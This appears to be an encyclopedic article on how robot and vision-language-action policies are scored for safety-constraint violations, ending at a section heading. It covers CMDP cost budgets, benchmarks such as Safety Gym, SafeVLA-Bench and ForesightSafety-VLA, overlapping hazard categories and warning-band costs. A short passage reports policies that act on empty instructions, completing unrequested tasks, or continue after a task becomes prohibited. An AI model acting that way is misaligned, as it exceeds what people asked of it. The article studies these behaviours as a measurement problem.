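# Constraint-Violation Costs in the Evaluation of Robot Policies

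## What a constraint cost is and how it came to be applied to robot policies

A constraint-violation cost is a numerical penalty that an evaluator gives a robot's control policy each time the robot breaks a stated safety rule, such as a limit on contact force or a minimum distance from a hot surface. The evaluator records it separately from any score for finishing the task. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning developed these costs to train agents that learn by trial and error under safety constraints. Since 2025, robotics researchers have also used them to grade vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which are models that map camera images and a language instruction directly to robot actions.

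A rollout, or episode, is one attempt at a task, from the initial state to success, failure or timeout. It consists of control steps, cycles in which the robot receives one command. At 20 Hz a step lasts 50 milliseconds, so a ten-second rollout has 200 steps. Each step has its own cost, and the sum of these over one rollout is the episode cost, which many papers call cumulative cost or CC. A policy counts as safe if its expected episode cost stays at or below a cost budget, which papers also call a "cost limit" or "cost threshold". This differs from a violation threshold, which is the physical limit, in newtons, centimetres or degrees, past which a step counts as a violation.

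### The constrained decision problem

The mathematics behind the budget is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward. Solving it means finding the policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The constrained version adds cost functions c₁ to cₖ and gives each its own budget, d₁ to dₖ. In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this as the standard way to state safety requirements for learning agents. The policies that count as safe form the feasible set:

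Π_C = { π : Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for i = 1, …, k }

Jᵢ(π) is the expected total of cost cᵢ when policy π controls the agent. The best policy is the policy in this set with the highest expected reward.

A policy that exceeds any one cost budget is infeasible, however well it performs the task. Lowering its cost further below the budget does not make it more feasible. Ray and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The definition limits expected cost, so a policy with zero cost in nine rollouts and a cost of 200 in the tenth averages 20 and meets a budget of 25. Other formulations limit the probability of a high-cost rollout or the mean cost of the worst rollouts.

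### Why safety gets its own signal

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for every violation and let the agent maximise the difference. Ray and colleagues raise two objections. First, no formula gives the right penalty for a safety requirement before training begins. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even if a fixed penalty produces a safe final policy, it does not address a requirement that the agent stay safe throughout training.

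*Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's announcement accompanying the paper, illustrates the first objection with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trip earns 10 and a collision costs 50. If driving recklessly allows twenty more trips for every extra collision, the car still comes out 150 ahead, and an agent that maximises reward will drift towards driving that way. Under constrained reinforcement learning, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it. The usual choice is a Lagrangian method, which raises the fine while the cost exceeds its limit and lowers it once the cost falls below that limit.

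Another argument for costs is that they can be reused across tasks. A cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be of little help in assembling another. This suits VLA policies, since a single policy may carry out dozens of tasks. Some constraints do not apply to every task, however. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a scoring framework for simulated tabletop and kitchen tasks, exempts wine-rack insertion from the rule against tilting a held object, because putting a bottle in the rack requires tilting it.

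Ray and colleagues also respond to a criticism from work on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. Agents learn the wrong behaviour when designers misspecify rewards. The criticism is that designers can misspecify a cost function just as badly, so constraints merely move the problem from one function to another. Ray and colleagues reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also be used to learn costs, and that splitting an agent's instructions into "do"s and "don't"s should make the safety part easier to learn and to transfer between tasks.

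This reply leaves much of the criticism unanswered. They describe its second half as a conjecture, and their experiments cannot test it because every cost in them is hand-written. Separating safety into its own column does let readers see which hazards the designer thought of and dispute the list. But a hazard missing from the list adds nothing to a policy's cost, however often the robot runs into it.

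### The Safety Gym convention

Safety Gym, the software that OpenAI released with the paper, places simulated robots in cluttered arenas and gives them simple jobs such as reaching a goal, pressing a button or pushing a box. The clutter includes hazards (circles on the floor that a robot can enter but should not), fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins. At every step the simulator returns a reward and, separately, one cost for each kind of unsafe element that carries a constraint, plus an aggregate cost. By default, a cost is 1 if the robot did the unsafe thing at that step and 0 if it did not. The aggregate is either the sum of the separate costs or a flag that is 1 when any of them is above zero. The two differ only when a robot violates more than one constraint in the same step. For example, a robot that knocks a vase while crossing a hazard has an aggregate cost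 of 2 under the sum and 1 under the flag.

For their own experiments Ray and colleagues chose the flag and folded all safety requirements into one constraint:

maximise E[ Σ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here rₜ and cₜ are the reward and the aggregate cost at step t. Every episode lasted 1,000 steps and the budget d was 25, so a policy could break a constraint on an average of 2.5% of its steps and still count as safe. The software does not impose this budget, which the paper describes as a hyperparameter for the system's human designer to choose.

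Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores costs, with a version that adds a Lagrangian penalty. Across the 18 constrained environments, the penalised version exceeded the cost budget by only 2.6% as much as PPO did, but it also earned only 24% of PPO's reward. High task scores in these environments came partly from unsafe behaviour. This was a good reason to report reward and cost separately, because a single combined score would have hidden the trade-off. The researchers therefore rank every agent that exceeds its cost budget below every agent that stays within it.

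Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, rebuilt the suite after support for part of its underlying software lapsed. They kept its three robots, its main tasks and its clutter, and added two more robots, velocity limits, tasks for several agents, tasks with camera input only, and a library of 16 algorithms. In one added task, which is close to robot manipulation, a pair of simulated hands throws and catches a ball. A step incurs a cost of 1 whenever a particular forefinger joint leaves the range from −10° to 10°, which is half the range it could otherwise use. Their comparison of algorithm implementations keeps the budget of 25.

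### From training signal to measurement

Safety Gym counts the violations an agent commits while learning as well as those of the finished policy, because Ray and colleagues expected training to shift into the real world. They therefore track a cost rate, the total cost divided by the number of training steps. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) still uses costs in training but evaluates only the final policy, with exploration noise switched off. Gronauer reasons that a policy from a simulator needs to be safe by the time someone transfers it to a real robot.

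*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) then applied the CMDP to VLA policies. Four of its authors had also worked on Safety-Gymnasium. Its simulated robot searches homes for objects and picks them up. The robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step on which it breaks a rule, such as the ban on touching dangerous equipment. A violation that unfolds over several steps incurs a cost of 1 at its last step. A Lagrangian method trains the policy to limit these costs.

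The same paper applies the cost to policies that had never trained on it. On the object-search task, the safety-trained policy averaged an episode cost of 1.854. FLaRe, which was tuned for task performance with reinforcement learning, averaged 12.356, and SPOC-DINOv2, which learned only from demonstrations, averaged 13.504. FLaRe found the object in 82.2% of episodes and the safety-trained policy in 86.5%, so success rates alone would not show most of the difference between them. Because only the safety-trained policy had been trained to reduce this cost, its low score is good evidence that the training worked on the hazards the cost covers, but weaker evidence that it worked on other hazards.

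More recent benchmarks use constraint violations only to evaluate policies, not to train them. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs existing policies through scenarios that contain hazards such as heated cookware, and ranks how safely each policy behaves during the task mainly by its cumulative cost. Fan and colleagues score completed rollouts without altering the policy or the task, and report how often and by how much a policy violates its constraints instead of a cumulative cost. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, they found that the fifteen policies with success rates above 90% still broke a safety rule in 18–28% of their rollouts.

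The cost serves a different purpose in evaluation than in training. During training, when the cost exceeds the budget, the algorithm raises the penalty and the policy's behaviour shifts. Evaluation does not correct the finished policy in this way. It measures the cost and uses the budget as the threshold for passing, so any error in the cost function directly affects the evaluation.

Most VLA policies, moreover, have never received a cost of any kind. According to a survey of the field by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, developers train most of them by behaviour cloning, that is, by imitation of recorded demonstrations. The training objective is

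L = −E[ Σ log π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l) ]

where aₜ is the demonstrator's action at step t, o≤ₜ is everything the robot has observed up to then, and l is the instruction. Minimising L makes the demonstrator's actions more probable. The formula contains neither a reward nor a cost. Careful demonstrators may well pass on some of their care, but no term in the objective marks an error that brings the arm closer to a hot pan as worse than an equal error in the other direction. An episode cost for such a policy therefore measures how much safe behaviour the demonstrations happened to transmit.

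These policies also usually cannot decline a task. A chat model can refuse a dangerous request in words, but a typical VLA policy outputs only motion. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six trained policies on LIBERO tasks with the instruction left empty. All six started to move in every episode, and five completed some task that nobody had requested in 30.5–94.0% of episodes. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which pair every input with a demonstrated action and contain no example of holding still. Adding "if no task is given do not move" before the instruction stopped none of the six.

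A policy therefore needs an added mechanism or further training to refuse. *HazardArena* (2026), a benchmark of hazards that depend on the meaning of a scene, uses a wrapper that can replace the policy's action with a command to hold still. Stopping partway through a task also carries risks. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes policies that continue a task after it has become prohibited, and others that respond unsafely, for instance by dropping the bottle they are holding. Evaluators therefore have almost no evidence of safety other than the robot's motion, which explains much of the appeal of a cost that anyone can compute from a recorded trajectory.

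*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a low cost may mean the robot took a safer path to the goal, or only that the episode ended before it got there. Evaluators should therefore read cost together with task completion and episode length. Comparing policies that finish the task in the same number of steps removes this ambiguity.

### Two policies and a hot pan

In an invented example, a robot carries a cup across a kitchen counter, past a hot pan, once under each of two policies. The evaluator assigns a cost to every step the robot spends within 10 cm of the pan, and to every step with a contact force above 200 N. Fan and colleagues adapt the force limit from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that covers contact between robots and people. Both rollouts succeed, and each lasts 200 steps, or ten seconds at 20 Hz.

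Policy A moves quickly past the pan, close to it, and at another point hits a shelf. Policy B spends a long time near the outer edge of the zone and hits nothing.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the hazard zone | 12 | 40 |
| Steps within 8 cm of the pan | 6 | 0 |
| Closest approach to the pan | 6 cm | 9 cm |
| Steps above 200 N | 1 (at 260 N) | 0 |
| Episode cost at 1 per violating step | 13 | 40 |

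Under the Safety Gym convention, Policy A incurs a cost of 12 for the zone and 1 for the shelf, while Policy B incurs 40, all for the zone. Adding up the separate costs gives the same totals as using the flag, because A's impact happens away from the pan. If every rollout went the same way, A would meet a budget of 25 and B would exceed it, although Ray and colleagues used that figure for episodes five times as long.

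By the count, B is about three times as bad as A, but this doesn't settle which policy is safer, because the count ignores how severe each violation is. B spends two seconds inside a zone that the evaluator wanted the robot to avoid, against 0.6 seconds for A, and more time near a hot pan means more time in which a small disturbance could cause a burn or a spill. But B never goes more than 1 cm into the zone, while A goes in by 4 cm and also hits a shelf with 30% more force than the ceiling allows. That impact adds 1 to A's total, the same amount that a twentieth of a second at 9 cm from the pan adds to B's.

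## Which hazards the benchmarks count

The evaluator chose to count only closeness to the pan and hard contact in the totals for Policies A and B. If Policy A had also tipped its cup over the counter, its episode cost would still have been 13. Benchmark designers differ considerably in which hazards they count, and these differences can change which of two policies looks safer.

### Arenas, homes and tabletops

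Safety Gym attaches costs to five types of element. Four of them (hazards, vases, pillars and gremlins) concern where the robot is or what it touches. The fifth is buttons, where the robot incurs a cost for pressing any button other than its current goal. Pressing the same button can therefore be the task in one episode and a violation in the next. This problem is much more common in manipulation, where the robot has to touch things to do anything.

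For their SafeVLA experiments, Zhang and colleagues built a household benchmark called Safety-CHORES in AI2-THOR, a simulator of furnished homes. It draws on 150,000 generated indoor scenes and has three types of task: finding an object, picking one up, and doing both in turn. Violations come from five "safety critical components":

- **Corners:** the robot drives into a confined space and gets stuck or collides repeatedly.
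- **Blind spots:** it hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but cannot see now.
- **Fragile collections:** it damages fragile items near the object it is handling.
- **Critical points:** it dislodges a precariously placed object, such as a knife on an edge, and the object falls.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something it should always avoid, such as an active stovetop or exposed wiring.

The rules for corners and dangerous equipment are yes/no tests on a single moment. They have the form

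φ(s, a) = 1 if and only if P_s(s) ∧ P_a(a) ∧ R(s, a)

where P_s is a condition on the state, P_a a condition on the action, and R the relation between them that creates the risk. For a stovetop, these might be that the burner is on, that the arm is moving, and that the movement brings the gripper into contact with the burner. The other three rules look for several events in a particular relation over time. A blind-spot violation, for instance, requires that the robot saw the obstacle, lost sight of it and then hit it. This makes the category partly a diagnosis. Two robots can hit the same chair equally hard, and only the one that had lost sight of the chair commits a blind-spot violation.

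Several members of the SafeVLA team also worked on a broader benchmark, *VLA-Arena* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its 170 tasks test safety, resistance to distractors, extrapolation and long task sequences. According to Fan and colleagues, the benchmark builds on LIBERO and has five suites of safety tasks. VLA-Arena extends BDDL, a language for defining household tasks, so that the task file includes safety constraints as well as the goal. The simulator then sums a cost along the trajectory. The documentation describes safety as avoiding static and moving obstacles and hazards. The project's leaderboard reports cumulative cost for the safety tasks but only success rates for the rest, so it shows no cost when a policy sweeps a glass off the table during a long-horizon task.

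ForesightSafety-VLA has the longest list, with 13 categories, but they are not 13 kinds of harm. Lyu and colleagues built five physical categories into 66 scenarios in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed manipulation:

- too much force or torque
- entering a heated or energised zone
- coming too close to an obstacle, edge or no-go area
- bringing the two arms too close together
- performing steps in the wrong order

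Lyu and colleagues created the scenarios by adding hazards to existing tasks, tightening the permitted limits, or inserting preconditions such as opening a container before putting something into it. Besides the physical categories, four categories concern the instruction, which may be dangerous, contradictory, ambiguous or hijacked by added text. Another four concern what the cameras show, for example under poor lighting or with a hazard partly hidden. Evaluators apply these eight categories to the same 66 scenarios to see whether they make physical violations more likely. For the physical categories, evaluators record a graded cost, which begins to accumulate shortly before the robot reaches a limit, and whether a violation actually occurred. Lyu and colleagues also monitor side effects, such as displaced distractor objects and signs of spilling.

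The lists so far mostly leave out people. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERO-Safety* that earlier safety evaluations, including VLA-Arena, mostly use "simple, inanimate tabletop obstacles". Their benchmark has 75 tasks in five suites. One requires the robot to grasp objects by a safe part, another to interact with a simulated person, and a third to avoid clutter on a table. In the fourth, the robot must steer around a human hand holding an object in mid-air, for which the designers generated 462 pairings of hand and object. The fifth contains dangerous instructions that a model should recognise and decline. Cui and colleagues test eight VLA policies on the first four suites and two models that specialise in reasoning about physical scenes on the fifth.

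Each physical constraint in LIBERO-Safety is a yes/no test at every time step. According to Fan and colleagues, the success condition also includes safety. Success rates from LIBERO-Safety and LIBERO therefore measure different things, because a robot in LIBERO can break things on its way to the goal and still succeed.

### Hazards that depend on the order of events

Some actions are unsafe only because of what came before them. A gripper that touches a clean bowl does no harm unless it has just handled raw chicken. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, express such rules in linear temporal logic over finite traces (LTLf), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Its operators include □ (always), ◇ (eventually) and U (until). Their rule for a stable grasp is

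□( ObjGrasped → (StableGrasp U ObjReleased) )

The formula requires that whenever the robot holds an object, its grasp stays stable until it releases the object. Software turns this formula into a small state machine that checks at each step whether the robot is holding an object, whether its grasp is stable, and whether it has released the object. A new grasp moves the machine into a waiting state, and a clean release moves it back. If the grasp becomes unstable before the release, the machine enters a failed state.

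A standard monitor would stay in that failed state for the rest of the rollout and could not register a second slip. Huang and colleagues therefore add a recovery condition that resets the monitor, so they can count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasts. They then divide the number of violations by the number of triggered events, which are the times the rule came into force. Without this division, a policy that grasps ten objects, and so has ten chances to drop one, could look worse than a policy that barely moves.

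SafeManip has ten such rule templates in eight categories, which draw on an American workplace-safety manual and the FDA Food Code. They cover collisions, stable grasps and cross-contamination, as well as whether a released object settles, whether it is safe to begin an action, whether the robot recovers after bumping a door or drawer, whether transferred contents stay in their container, and whether the robot reaches into enclosures safely. The monitors run on 40 existing LIBERO tasks and on 50 tasks from RoboCasa-365, a suite of simulated kitchen chores.

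*MANIGUARD* (2026) also uses temporal-logic monitors. It criticises LIBERO-based safety tests for relying mainly on single-state checks, which make it hard to express rules about timing or order. According to Fan and colleagues, it gives yes/no verdicts, has 200 tasks of its own and uses a Franka robot arm.

### New scenes or existing tasks

Lyu and colleagues argue that designers should build safety into a scene from the start, because risk depends on where the hazards are and how much room the robot has. Fan and colleagues take the opposite approach in SafeVLA-Bench, which scores recordings of unaltered LIBERO and RoboCasa-365 tasks. Its eight constraint families cover:

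- **the surrounding scene:** force between arm and furniture, force between a held object and furniture, peak force over all contacts, and displacement of bystander objects
- **the held object:** tilt during transport, and slipping in the grasp
- **the robot itself:** joint torque, and collision of the arm with itself

Purpose-built scenes guarantee that a policy encounters the hazard, but they often require fine-tuning on new tasks, and their success rates cannot be compared with published ones. Scoring existing tasks avoids both drawbacks, and it let Fan and colleagues evaluate 24 policies. But it can find only hazards that the original designers happened to include, and LIBERO was not designed to test for burns.

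| Benchmark | Simulator and tasks | Hazards that count | Form of verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | MuJoCo arenas; 18 constrained environments | Hazards, vases, pillars, wrong buttons, gremlins | Cost, 0 or 1 per step by default |
| Safety-CHORES | AI2-THOR homes; 3 task types | Corners, blind spots, fragile collections, critical points, dangerous equipment | Cost of 1 per violating step or completed sequence |
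| VLA-Arena | LIBERO-based; 170 tasks, with 5 safety suites | Static and moving obstacles and hazards | Cost summed along the trajectory |
| ForesightSafety-VLA | RoboTwin; 66 scenarios | Force, heat or energy, boundaries, arm separation, order of steps, side effects | Graded cost, plus yes/no |
| LIBERO-Safety | LIBERO-based; 75 tasks | Unsafe grasps, people, clutter, hand-held objects, dangerous instructions | Yes/no, included in success |
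| SafeManip | RoboCasa-365 (50 tasks) and LIBERO (40) | Eight categories of contact, handling, hygiene and sequencing | Yes/no, counted per triggered event |
| ManiGuard | 200 tasks of its own, plus a Franka arm | Violations of temporal-logic rules | Yes/no |
| SafeVLA-Bench | LIBERO (40 tasks) and RoboCasa-365 (18) | Eight families covering scene, held object and robot | Yes/no, plus graded depth of the worst violation |

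### What the lists leave out

SafeVLA-Bench has no category for heat, spilled liquid or closeness to people, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. Its simulated scenes contain no people, and the simulators do not record the signals needed to score burns or actual spills. The benchmark uses the tilt of a held object as a proxy for spilling.

This omission would reverse the ranking of the two policies in the invented kitchen. If the pan doesn't count, Policy B's cost falls from 40 to 0, and Policy A's falls from 13 to 1 because its impact with the shelf still counts.

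Other benchmarks fill some of these gaps. ForesightSafety-VLA includes heated zones, and LIBERO-Safety includes people and hands. *OopsieVerse* (2026) converts contact forces, temperature changes and contact with liquids into mechanical, thermal and fluid damage. Evaluators must add its damage model to the simulator to get these signals, so they cannot simply rescore old recordings. They also cannot add up a policy's results across benchmarks, because one benchmark produces a graded cost, another counts triggered events, and another produces a success rate that already accounts for safety.

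A benchmark may also omit a hazard because no one can justify a limit for it, even when the data are available. As a test, Fan and colleagues added a limit on contact torque, which would catch a robot prying at a drawer or wedging its gripper under a fixture. Their LIBERO recordings already contained the data. The change took 87 added lines across seven files, and rescoring 600 rollouts under the new and existing rules took 1.3 seconds. The new rule flagged 4.0–6.5% of rollouts for the three policies they tried, including many that the existing rules had passed. They left it out of the official score because its limit of 87 newton-metres came from the datasheet for the arm's joints, and they found no good reason to apply that number to contact with an outside object.

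Their decision is defensible, since an arbitrary limit would produce arbitrary violations, but it skews the list towards hazards that already have a published number. They also leave out limits on gripper speed, acceleration and jerk, because the recordings lack the context, such as distance to a person, needed to identify fast movement as a definite household risk.

Evaluations on real hardware can count even fewer hazards. Fan and colleagues ran a pilot with a low-cost arm that had no suitable force or torque sensors, so they could score only two of the eight hazard families, bystander displacement and grasp stability, by watching video. They found violations in 4 of 26 successful rollouts, or 15%. The same policy architecture, SmolVLA, had violations in about 16% of its successes on simulated LIBERO tasks. The similarity between these rates means little because the tasks differed and the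 hardware figure excludes every violation of the force limits.

A benchmark can also include a category that doesn't affect its results. In SafeVLA-Bench's simulated results, no policy exceeded the limits on joint torque or grasp slip, and the slip rule was not available on RoboCasa-365. All the differences between policies in the benchmark's safety rates therefore come from the other six categories.

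### One collision in several categories

When Policy A hits the shelf with 260 N, it breaks two of SafeVLA-Bench's 200 N limits, one on force between the arm and furniture and one on peak force across all contacts. If the impact also moves a salt shaker by more than 5 mm, it breaks the rule on bystander displacement. An evaluator who adds a penalty of 1 for each constraint family broken would then add 3 for a single mistake.

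Fan and colleagues avoid this in their headline figure. A rollout is unsafe if it breaks any applicable rule, and breaking three rules makes it no more unsafe than breaking one. They warn that the violation rates for the individual families overlap and do not add up to the overall rate. Their RoboCasa-365 results for two policies, π₀ and GR00T-N1.5, show what happens if someone adds them up anyway:

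| | π₀ | GR00T-N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with any violation | 55.9% | 59.3% |
| Sum of the rates for all families | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Same sum without the two furniture families | 65.6% | 69.8% |

π₀ is safer than GR00T-N1.5 by the share of unsafe rollouts but less safe by the sum across hazard families. The two furniture families cause this reversal. π₀ exceeded the limit on force between arm and furniture in 27.8% of its rollouts, against 21.8% for GR00T-N1.5, and the sum counts those contacts again under peak force. GR00T-N1.5 more often tilted the object it was carrying, which counts under only one family. Removing the two furniture families makes π₀ the safer policy again. The gap between the policies is small, and chance may explain some of it, but all three rows describe the same 900 rollouts per policy.

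Overlapping categories are still useful for diagnosis. They can show an engineer whether the arm or the object in its gripper hit the cupboard, which a single total for peak force would not reveal. But when an evaluator adds categories together, each overlap gives extra weight to one kind of event, usually without anyone having decided that the event deserves it. The same problem can arise in Safety-CHORES, where a robot that knocks a glass off a crowded shelf may have both damaged a fragile collection and disturbed a critical point. Safety Gym's single flag per step would prevent this double counting, but it would also count two unrelated harms in the same step as one.

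### Rules that do not fit the task

SafeVLA-Bench limits tilt to 15° but exempts one task, inserting a bottle into a wine rack, which takes a tilt of about 60°. Fan and colleagues derive this and similar exemptions from a registry of tags and rules.

The tags describe the benchmark, the task and the object. Benchmark tags list the signals the simulator records. Task tags follow from one of seven templates, such as picking and placing, turning a knob, or opening a drawer. Object tags record properties such as whether the object can spill. Each safety rule applies only if all the tags it requires are present and none of the tags it excludes are. For example, the rule on bystander displacement requires that the simulator track bystanders and that the task call for it. The rule does not apply if the goal is to move a door, drawer or knob, because the software would otherwise treat the moving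 part as a disturbed bystander.

An evaluator could instead write a separate list of rules for each task. VLA-Arena comes close to this, because it sets its constraints in the individual task definitions. The registry lets critics inspect a small set of general rules and prevents anyone from quietly exempting an awkward task. Fan and colleagues made no exceptions for individual tasks. SafeManip similarly ties its rules to objects, using a catalogue of 262 kinds of object and fixture with properties such as "fragile" or "microwavable". A single rule against heating unsuitable items then covers every relevant pair of appliance and contents.

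Exemptions in the registry last for the whole episode, so they can also excuse violations that the task does not require. The tilt rule is off when the robot moves the wine bottle to the rack, so the robot can turn the bottle upside down on the way without breaking it. In one LIBERO task, the robot turns on a stove and then puts a moka pot on it. Turning the knob exempts the task from the rule on bystander displacement, so the robot can also shove another object aside while carrying the pot. Fan and colleagues accept such missed violations in order to avoid false ones. Rules that respond to events, as in SafeManip, can be more selective because they can start when the robot grasps an object and end when it lets go.

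Under the registry, tasks also differ in how many ways a robot can fail them. Between three and seven of the eight families apply to each task, with an average of 4.4 on the LIBERO-Goal suite and 5.2 on LIBERO-10. A lower safety rate on LIBERO-10 may therefore partly reflect the larger number of families that apply to its tasks.

### When every success is a violation

Even with the registry in place, Fan and colleagues found that every policy had some unsafe successful rollouts on 26 of the 58 tasks. On 15 tasks, at least 20% of each policy's successes were unsafe, and on four, more than half were. On one RoboCasa-365 task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every success of every policy broke a rule. Only one of the 58 tasks had no violations under any policy.

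This may be a fault in the task. The policies differ in architecture and training, so a failure they all share may well have a cause outside them. The drawer may leave too little room for the gripper, or 200 N may be the wrong limit for contact with a cupboard, since Fan and colleagues borrowed it from a specification about contact with people. The simulator could also be at fault, because they caution that its contact forces may be inaccurate.

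But the policies share training that does not penalize hard contact. If they all learned from demonstrators who bumped the drawer, they would all bump it, even if it was easy to avoid. A high figure describes only the best policy tested, and Fan and colleagues themselves say it does not prove that a violation was unavoidable.

Separating the two explanations requires knowing whether a clean success is possible. Their own attempt to make a policy safer provides part of the answer. They ran the policy π₀.₅ eight times from each of 20 starting positions on each task in the LIBERO-Spatial suite. On the task of moving a bowl from a ramekin to a plate, the policy produced both clean and unsafe successes from 19 of the 20 positions, so the task did not force the violation. They then trained the policy to prefer the clean attempts. On separate test positions, its unsafe successes on this task fell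 from 15 in 20 rollouts to between 5 and 8, depending on the training run, so most of them had been due to the policy. On a similar task with a bowl next to a cookie box, three starting positions yielded unsafe successes and no clean ones, but eight attempts per position by one policy are too few to tell whether a clean success is possible.

LIBERO-Safety offers more direct evidence on whether its tasks can be completed without collisions. Cui and colleagues used a motion planner to generate 19,664 collision-free demonstrations for 40 of the 75 tasks, and had people screen them. It is therefore hard to argue that a policy's collision on one of those 40 tasks was unavoidable. The hardest level of each suite has no such demonstrations, so collisions there may be unavoidable.

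In SafeManip, by contrast, some violations certainly come from the task, because the scripts for certain kitchen tasks include cross-contamination whatever the policy does. The policies averaged between 1.15 and 1.96 violations per triggered event in this category. The average can exceed one because a robot can break the rule repeatedly before anything is sanitised. Huang and colleagues treat these figures as a property of the benchmark and exclude them from the colour scale they use to compare policies.

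Built-in violations harm an evaluation more than an equal increase in every policy's cost would. On the drawer task, only failed rollouts could count as safe, so a policy could improve its safety rate by failing more often. An evaluator could exempt the drawer from the force limits, but then a robot that slams into it would also pass. A higher limit for that task would still catch the slam, provided someone first established how much force a careful robot needs.

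## Hazard zones and safety margins

Before an evaluator can assign a cost for getting too close to a hot pan, someone has to define "too close". The kitchen example used a zone of 10 cm, and the totals of 13 for Policy A and 40 for Policy B depend on that distance. They also depend on details the example left open, such as which part of the robot has to come within 10 cm and whether the evaluator measures from the pan's rim or its centre.

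### Three ways to turn a distance into a cost

Let dₜ be the distance between the robot and the hazard at control step t, and r the radius of the hazard zone. The simplest cost is an indicator:

cₜ = 1 if dₜ ≤ r, and 0 otherwise

The total cost over a rollout is the number of steps the robot spent in the zone, which is easy to check and to convert into time. However, a gripper 1 mm inside the zone incurs the same cost as one resting on the pan.

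A depth cost grows as the robot moves further in:

cₜ = κ · max(0, r − dₜ)

Here κ is the cost per unit of depth. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation describes a hazard cost of this kind, which starts when the agent's distance from the hazard's centre is no larger than the hazard's size and grows with depth. Ji and colleagues quote the lines of Safety Gym's code that replace any cost above zero with 1, and object that this loses information. For example, they think a robot that hits a vase should incur a different cost depending on how fast the vase moves afterwards.

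Switching between the two forms changes the unit of the total cost, so the cost budget has to change too. If the zone has a radius of 0.2 m and κ is 1 per metre, a robot parked at the centre takes 125 steps to reach a cost of 25, compared with 25 steps under the indicator.

The third form, a buffer cost, starts before the robot enters the zone. The evaluator adds a warning band of width ε around the zone, and the cost rises as the robot moves inwards from the band's outer edge.

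### The two thresholds in ForesightSafety-VLA

Lyu and colleagues use a buffer cost for all their physical hazards. For each kind of hazard k, they compute a signed margin qₖ, which is larger when the robot is safer. The heat margin is the distance to the heated region minus a minimum safe radius. The obstacle margin is the clearance minus the smallest allowed gap, and the margin for two arms is their separation minus a minimum spacing. The force margin is the allowed force minus the measured force. Rules about the order of steps involve no distance, so the software derives a number from whether the precondition holds.

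Two thresholds, 0 and εₖ, divide the possible values of the margin:

| Margin | Status | Cost at this step |
|---|---|---|
| qₖ ≥ εₖ | Safe | None |
| 0 ≤ qₖ < εₖ | Warning | Rises as qₖ falls |
| qₖ < 0 | Hard violation | Continues to rise, and the evaluator records a violation |

The cost is

cₖ = gₖ( max(0, εₖ − qₖ) )

where gₖ is a function that is never negative and gives larger costs to deeper incursions. Take a pan with a safe radius of 8 cm, a warning band of 2 cm, and the simplest choice of g, which leaves its input unchanged. A gripper 11 cm from the pan has a margin of 3 cm and incurs no cost. At 9 cm the margin is 1 cm and the cost is 1. At 6 cm the margin is −2 cm, the cost is 4, and the evaluator records a hard violation.

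With this g, the cost does not jump at the hard threshold. It is 1.9 at 8.1 cm and 2.1 at 7.9 cm. For a distance margin, q = d − r, so ε − q equals (r + ε) − d. The buffer cost is therefore a depth cost for a larger zone of radius r + ε, with the hard threshold inside it at r. A reader who sees only the episode cost cannot tell whether the robot crossed that threshold, which is a good reason to report hard violations separately, as Lyu and colleagues do.

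Lyu and colleagues also count the steps on which the margin is below ε, and call this count risk exposure time. For a distance, it is the plain indicator cost with the larger radius. They illustrate its use with a rollout in which a robot successfully lifts a pot:

| Hazard | Share of episode in the warning band or beyond | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|
| Force or torque | About 5% | No |
| Heat | About 40% | No |
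| Spatial boundary | About 60% | Yes |
| Any of the three | About 62% | Yes |

An evaluator who recorded only hard violations would see one brief boundary crossing and no heat violations. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the main risk in this episode was prolonged exposure. This is plausible but depends on the width of the bands, and the paper gives no values for ε or g. Spending 40% of an episode within 1 cm of the heat limit is worrying, but a robot that has to lift a pot may be unable to avoid spending that long within 20 cm of it.

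The two hazards also overlapped. The robot spent 60% of the episode near a boundary and only 62% near any hazard, so it was near both a boundary and the heat for at least 38% of the episode. The benchmark's cumulative cost adds up the weighted costs of all hazards, so the robot also incurred a boundary cost on most of the steps it spent close to the heat.

The width of the warning band also complicates comparisons between hazards. Heat was the hardest of the five physical categories. OpenVLA-OFT, the strongest of the four policies in the main comparison, had an average normalised cost of 0.26 on heat scenarios and 0.14 on step-ordering scenarios. ACT, the weakest, had 0.54 and 0.29. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gap to the fine spatial reasoning that nearby hazards require, but a wider warning band for heat could also raise its cost. Safe success rates are better evidence, because only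 hard violations count against them. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded safely in 35% of heat episodes and 47% of ordering episodes, and ACT in 12% and 27%. These rates don't depend on ε, but they do depend on the safe radius and task difficulty.

### The cup and the pan with a smaller zone

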